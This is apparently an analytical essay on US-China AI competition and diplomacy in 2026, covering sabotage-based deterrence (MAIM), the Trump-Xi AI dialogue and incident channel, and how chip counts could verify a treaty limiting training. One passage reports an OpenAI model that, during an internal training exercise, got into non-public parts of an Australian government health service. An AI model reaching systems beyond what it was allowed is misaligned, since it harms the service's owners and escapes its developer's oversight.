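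Since that analysis, Trump has put one person in charge of coordinating AI policy. In October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Together with the plan to move CAISI's officials, this could bring expertise and authority closer together. But the president said the group's purpose was to keep America in the lead, and Beijing may trust an intelligence chief less than it would another official.

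### What the measurements can bear

General measures of government don't settle which way these trends are going. Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. Its score for the United States fell from 94 in 2010 to 83 in 2020, when China scored 9. The score partly reflects a country's ability to correct its mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether anyone in the government can test a model. The World Bank's government-effectiveness index is more relevant because it covers the civil service and the quality of policy, but it relies on surveys and expert opinion and rates the government as a whole. Neither measure would show that a testing office very important to AI safety had lost two directors in four months.

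The more specific evidence covers too short a period to show a trend. Most of what happened to CAISI took place in one year under one administration, and a new president or Congress could reverse it. American capacity may therefore change more from one election to the next than it does through gradual drift over a decade. China's leadership changes less often, so the strengths and weaknesses of its institutions may last longer.

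Few authors have tried to quantify how institutional capacity changes the risk. Vaintrob calls a collapse in state capacity and a rushed adoption of AI worryingly probable, but gives no probabilities. Shih doesn't estimate how likely the party would be to stop a rogue AI in time. Taylor comes closest, by assuming that better preparation would help make a seizure of power in the United States less likely in 2035 than in 2027. If that chance didn't fall, Taylor's score for 2035 would be about 8% lower, but still the highest of the three dates.

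## Whether the rivals could hold each other back

Neither country can order the other to slow down, so each would have to deter its rival with threats or reach an agreement with it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threats already exist. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect a devastating one in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

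A rival might begin the sabotage by recruiting an employee to tamper with a model, or by hacking a training run so that it quietly goes wrong. If that failed, it could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps predictable, to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let rivals see enough of what happens inside to know when there is no need to attack.

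For the threat to deter anyone, four things have to be true:

- Each country can see roughly how close the other is to superintelligence.
- Each can reach the other's data centres, chips or staff, and do enough damage to matter.
- Each believes that the other would really attack.
- Both know which step would provoke an attack.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that AI fits these conditions much less well than nuclear weapons do. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and often in secret, so a government might not know when to act or whether its sabotage had worked. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, is more sympathetic to the idea. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that the plan has to change before it can deter, and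 that the line for taking action has to come earlier, because a state that waited for clear signs of an intelligence explosion might have too little time left to stop it.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so a country can avoid punishment by not attacking. MAIM requires a country to strike a rival that hasn't attacked anyone and may have nuclear weapons.

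Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty. A company deciding whether to spend $100 billion on a data centre might hesitate over even a modest chance of losing it, and the largest data centres are hard to hide or move. This is a good reply for projects that depend on such data centres, but it is weaker once a model is finished, because its owner can copy the weights to other sites.

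Small acts of sabotage would also have to succeed repeatedly. If each successful hack delayed the leading developer by three weeks, a rival would need about 17 successes a year to stop its progress, and the developer would learn from each one. A government also can't easily use this ability to deter rivals, because it would have to reveal its way into a data centre, and the owner would then close it. Rendall and colleagues point out that secret sabotage could also lead a country to overestimate its strength when entering a confrontation, because it wouldn't know that hackers had already compromised its systems.

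MAIM also conflicts with better security, which nearly everyone else in this debate wants. Guards, background checks and isolated networks keep Chinese spies away from American models, but they also stop China from seeing how advanced those models are and from interfering with them. If peace depends on MAIM, each improvement in security makes that peace less stable. Covert tampering may also be dangerous in itself. A hacker who damages a training run might cause the model to fail, or might produce one that works well but has a goal nobody intended.

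### When a government would strike first

The last steps of MAIM are what scholars of war call preventive attacks, in which a country uses force now because it expects to be weaker later. Governments have considered such attacks on nuclear programmes many times and have usually decided against them. For example, American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but the United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The countries that did attack mostly chose targets that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

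The results have been mixed even then. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for hacking a data centre. It destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them fairly quickly.

An attack's effectiveness determines how much risk leaders should accept in launching it. Suppose they consider permanent domination by a rival half as bad as nuclear war. If an attack would make domination 20 percentage points less likely, they should accept up to a 10% risk that it starts a nuclear war. If it would only delay the rival a little, making domination 4 points less likely, they should accept at most a 2% risk.

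By this reasoning, an open attack on American or Chinese data centres becomes more likely if leaders believe that AI could give their rival a decisive advantage and that one well-aimed strike could remove it. Such a strike is more tempting when the best chips are concentrated at a few enormous sites. Spreading the chips out reduces the temptation but makes it harder to verify compliance with an agreement.

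### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The diplomatic record of 2026 is longer than that of any earlier year but contains few commitments. China announced a dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May, but gave no date. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the American think tank CSIS, noted at the time that Washington had issued no similar statement.

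The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

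At their Washington summit days later, Trump and Xi approved both ideas. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

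Neither announcement defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A case from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick call from Washington could have calmed them. But Washington would first have had to learn of the intrusion from OpenAI,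 decide that it was serious enough to report, and admit that an American developer had lost track of its model. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The channel would be even more useful if governments relied on sabotage to deter each other, because an American developer whose training run failed would have to wonder whether the cause was an accident or a Chinese attack.

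### What happened in November

In a speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said Trump's next meeting with Xi, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the agenda mentioned no such exchange.

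Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it.

The one new result was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first aim covers far more than the second, since most military decisions are not major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

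It extends Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such promises. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand", to launch its missiles if a first strike killed its leaders, and a country that feared it was falling behind might want something similar. A promise of human involvement is also nearly impossible to check from outside, because a drone that waits for permission looks like one that doesn't. Even if both countries keep the promise, officials in a hurry may approve whatever the AI recommends.

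The dialogue may not have taken place in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, no separate date for it was public, and Bessent did not mention a session when he described what the trip achieved. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as due that month. The two governments missed the only deadline they had set, unless the leaders' own conversation counted as the dialogue or officials met without announcing it.

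Abiri thinks the channel is a good first step but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would at least begin to affect how the two countries build AI. Nothing the two countries agreed to in 2026 limits a model's training, its size or its use inside the company that made it.

### How inspectors would check a limit on training

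Limiting training would require verification, meaning ways for each country to check that the other complies. Most proposals start with chips, because they are the one ingredient of AI that inspectors can count. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

C = N × F × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, F is how many operations each can do per second, u is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a treaty banned runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. With 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and 40% of that speed achieved in practice, a developer would reach the limit after about 290 days. An inspector who knows N and F can therefore work out how long a forbidden run would take.

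Counting new chips is feasible in principle because few factories can make advanced ones, and there is a good precedent for monitoring a factory's output. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But inspectors would also need to know how many chips each country already has. China's stock includes large numbers of smuggled chips, whose owners have strong reasons not to declare them, and chips made in domestic factories that no foreigner inspects.

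The next step is to find the data centres. A site with 100,000 chips uses well over 100 megawatts, and satellite images can show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 1,000 chips needs less than two megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory might use. A developer could also split a training run among several small sites, though this would slow the training.

Finally, inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing, because both countries would presumably keep their data centres running to serve customers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record the state of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could check the record by repeating small parts of the run. Another possibility is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data,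 so that they can answer users' questions but can't easily train a large model together.

Both methods need equipment that the owner can't tamper with, and most existing chips weren't designed to prevent tampering. Developers would also fear that foreign inspectors were there to steal their models. And training a model has become harder to distinguish from using it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes a huge number of attempts at a task and then learns from the successful ones, which means much of the training looks like ordinary use to an inspector.

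Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements. An AI inspector could examine a rival's data centre and report only whether it broke the rules. But both countries would have to trust the inspector, and they would have made the agreement because neither knows how to make sure an advanced AI can be trusted.

### When training needs fewer chips

Better algorithms are the most serious problem, because they let a developer train the same model with less hardware. Amodei estimated in early 2025 that the cost of reaching a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. If that continued, a model that took 100,000 chips when a treaty was signed would take 25,000 a year later and fewer than 1,600 after three years. A limit fixed at 10²⁷ operations would soon allow models far more capable than those it was meant to prevent.

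Cheating would also become easier. The table shows how many years would pass before a hidden stock of chips was enough to train the forbidden model, if the treaty did not slow research on algorithms.

| Share of the necessary chips that a country has hidden | Chips needed halve each year | Fall fourfold | Fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years | 1.7 | 1 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 3 |

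The last column might apply if AI were doing most of the research. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence for ten years. Even if the number of chips needed only halved each year, it would fall from 100,000 to about 100 in that time, which is too few for inspectors to find.

Actual progress would probably be slower, because finding better algorithms takes large experiments, and the treaty would restrict those too. A country that cheated would also have to keep its project hidden for the whole period. If the other country had a 30% chance each year of finding a secret project, it would have about a 69% chance of finding it within 3.3 years. It could find the project through hacking, satellites, defectors or disgruntled employees.

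Chip limits can therefore probably support a pause of a year or two, and perhaps somewhat longer if inspectors tighten the limit as algorithms improve. A ten-year pause would also have to restrict research, which means tracking what a few thousand people are working on. That is more intrusive than counting chips and much easier to evade. Most of the safety arguments in this debate are for a short pause.

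### Four proposals

The most modest proposal for pacing is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. It asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't call for a slowdown, so a government can support it without believing that AI has to slow down now. This is a sensible place to start because much of the verification equipment doesn't exist yet.

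Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. These limits would still apply as algorithms improve, because they are based on what a model can do, however few chips it took to train.

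But someone then has to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. He published Anthropic's figures anyway and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

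Perplexity would be even less reliable between hostile countries, because inspectors can measure it only for models they know about, and they would most want to measure secret ones. A limit on ability would still need chip counts and inspections to support it.

In Plan A of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence by ten years. This would give researchers far more time, but it would require more verification than the other proposals, and for longer.

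Matt Sheehan and others at the Carnegie Endowment favour cooperation on safety that doesn't depend on limits. American and Chinese researchers could compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, or of keeping them contained, while their countries kept competing. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings has likewise said cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

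| Proposal | What it would limit | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing at first | Government support for developing the tools |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed human ability | A measure of ability that developers can't game |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Any superintelligence before 2040 | Verification that works for a decade |
| Joint safety research | Nothing | Agreement on what is safe to share |

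Joint research is the easiest of these to start but the least able to stop a race. If a Chinese company learned a better test for deception from an American company, it would still have to decide what to do when its own model failed the test and a competitor was close behind. The research would help most if the two countries later adopted the tests as standards in an agreement, since each would already understand and somewhat trust them.

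### Whether China would cheat

Sceptics of an AI treaty can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then for two decades ran an enormous secret programme to make them. AI resembles biology more than missiles because the same laboratories and skills have peaceful uses. The trade in smuggled chips also shows that Chinese companies can already evade rules that a foreign government enforces. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China gains by slowing everyone else, and that argument would apply to a treaty that only one side obeyed.

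But the 1972 treaty had no inspections, so it is better evidence against trusting promises than against verification. An agreement also only has to make cheating slow enough, and discovery likely enough, that the other country could probably respond before a secret project won. A larger American lead in chips makes this easier, because the United States could resume development at full speed and overtake a small hidden project.

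That advantage makes the agreement harder to sell in Beijing. A freeze would keep China in second place, and a limit proportional to existing chips would make that position formal. In 1922 Japan accepted a naval treaty that allowed it three battleships for every five American and five British ones. It came to resent the ratio and left the treaty at the end of 1936. While the treaty lasted, all three navies built more large cruisers, because it didn't limit their number. AI companies might similarly switch to reinforcement learning under a perplexity limit. China would probably want something in return for staying behind, such as access to American models or looser chip controls, and American critics would object to both.

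MAIM and an agreement could each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Inspections would let each country see the other's progress, which deterrence requires, and a treaty would define which step would trigger sabotage. The threat of sabotage, in turn, would give a country that found a secret project a way to respond other than racing.

### Whether the United States would bind itself

Chinese sceptics have an equally good case. In 2002 the United States left a treaty on missile defence, and in 2019 it left the treaty that had put inspectors in Votkinsk, though it had accused Russia of violating it. A new treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and a president who made a deal without the Senate couldn't stop the next one from abandoning it. The current administration doesn't want limits anyway. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that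 dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Bessent argued in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Bessent also said that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI. He was defending a narrow promise, but a president could also agree to precautions against losing control of AI and still want to win. This applies only to precautions that cause little delay, because a limit that caused months of delay would make competition a concern again.

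American politics could also change faster than the sceptics suppose. Democrats take over Congress in January, and the heads of the largest AI companies have asked for a slower pace. If Congress passed something like Amodei's domestic legislation, the United States would have inspectors in its own laboratories and a legal way to hold companies back. It could then offer China a limit and show that it was able to keep it, which it can't do now. Both governments would still need officials who could negotiate the details.

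Trump and Xi expect to meet again at a summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Publishing a definition of an AI incident would be an easy test of whether they mean to go beyond talks, since neither country would have to give up any of its lead.
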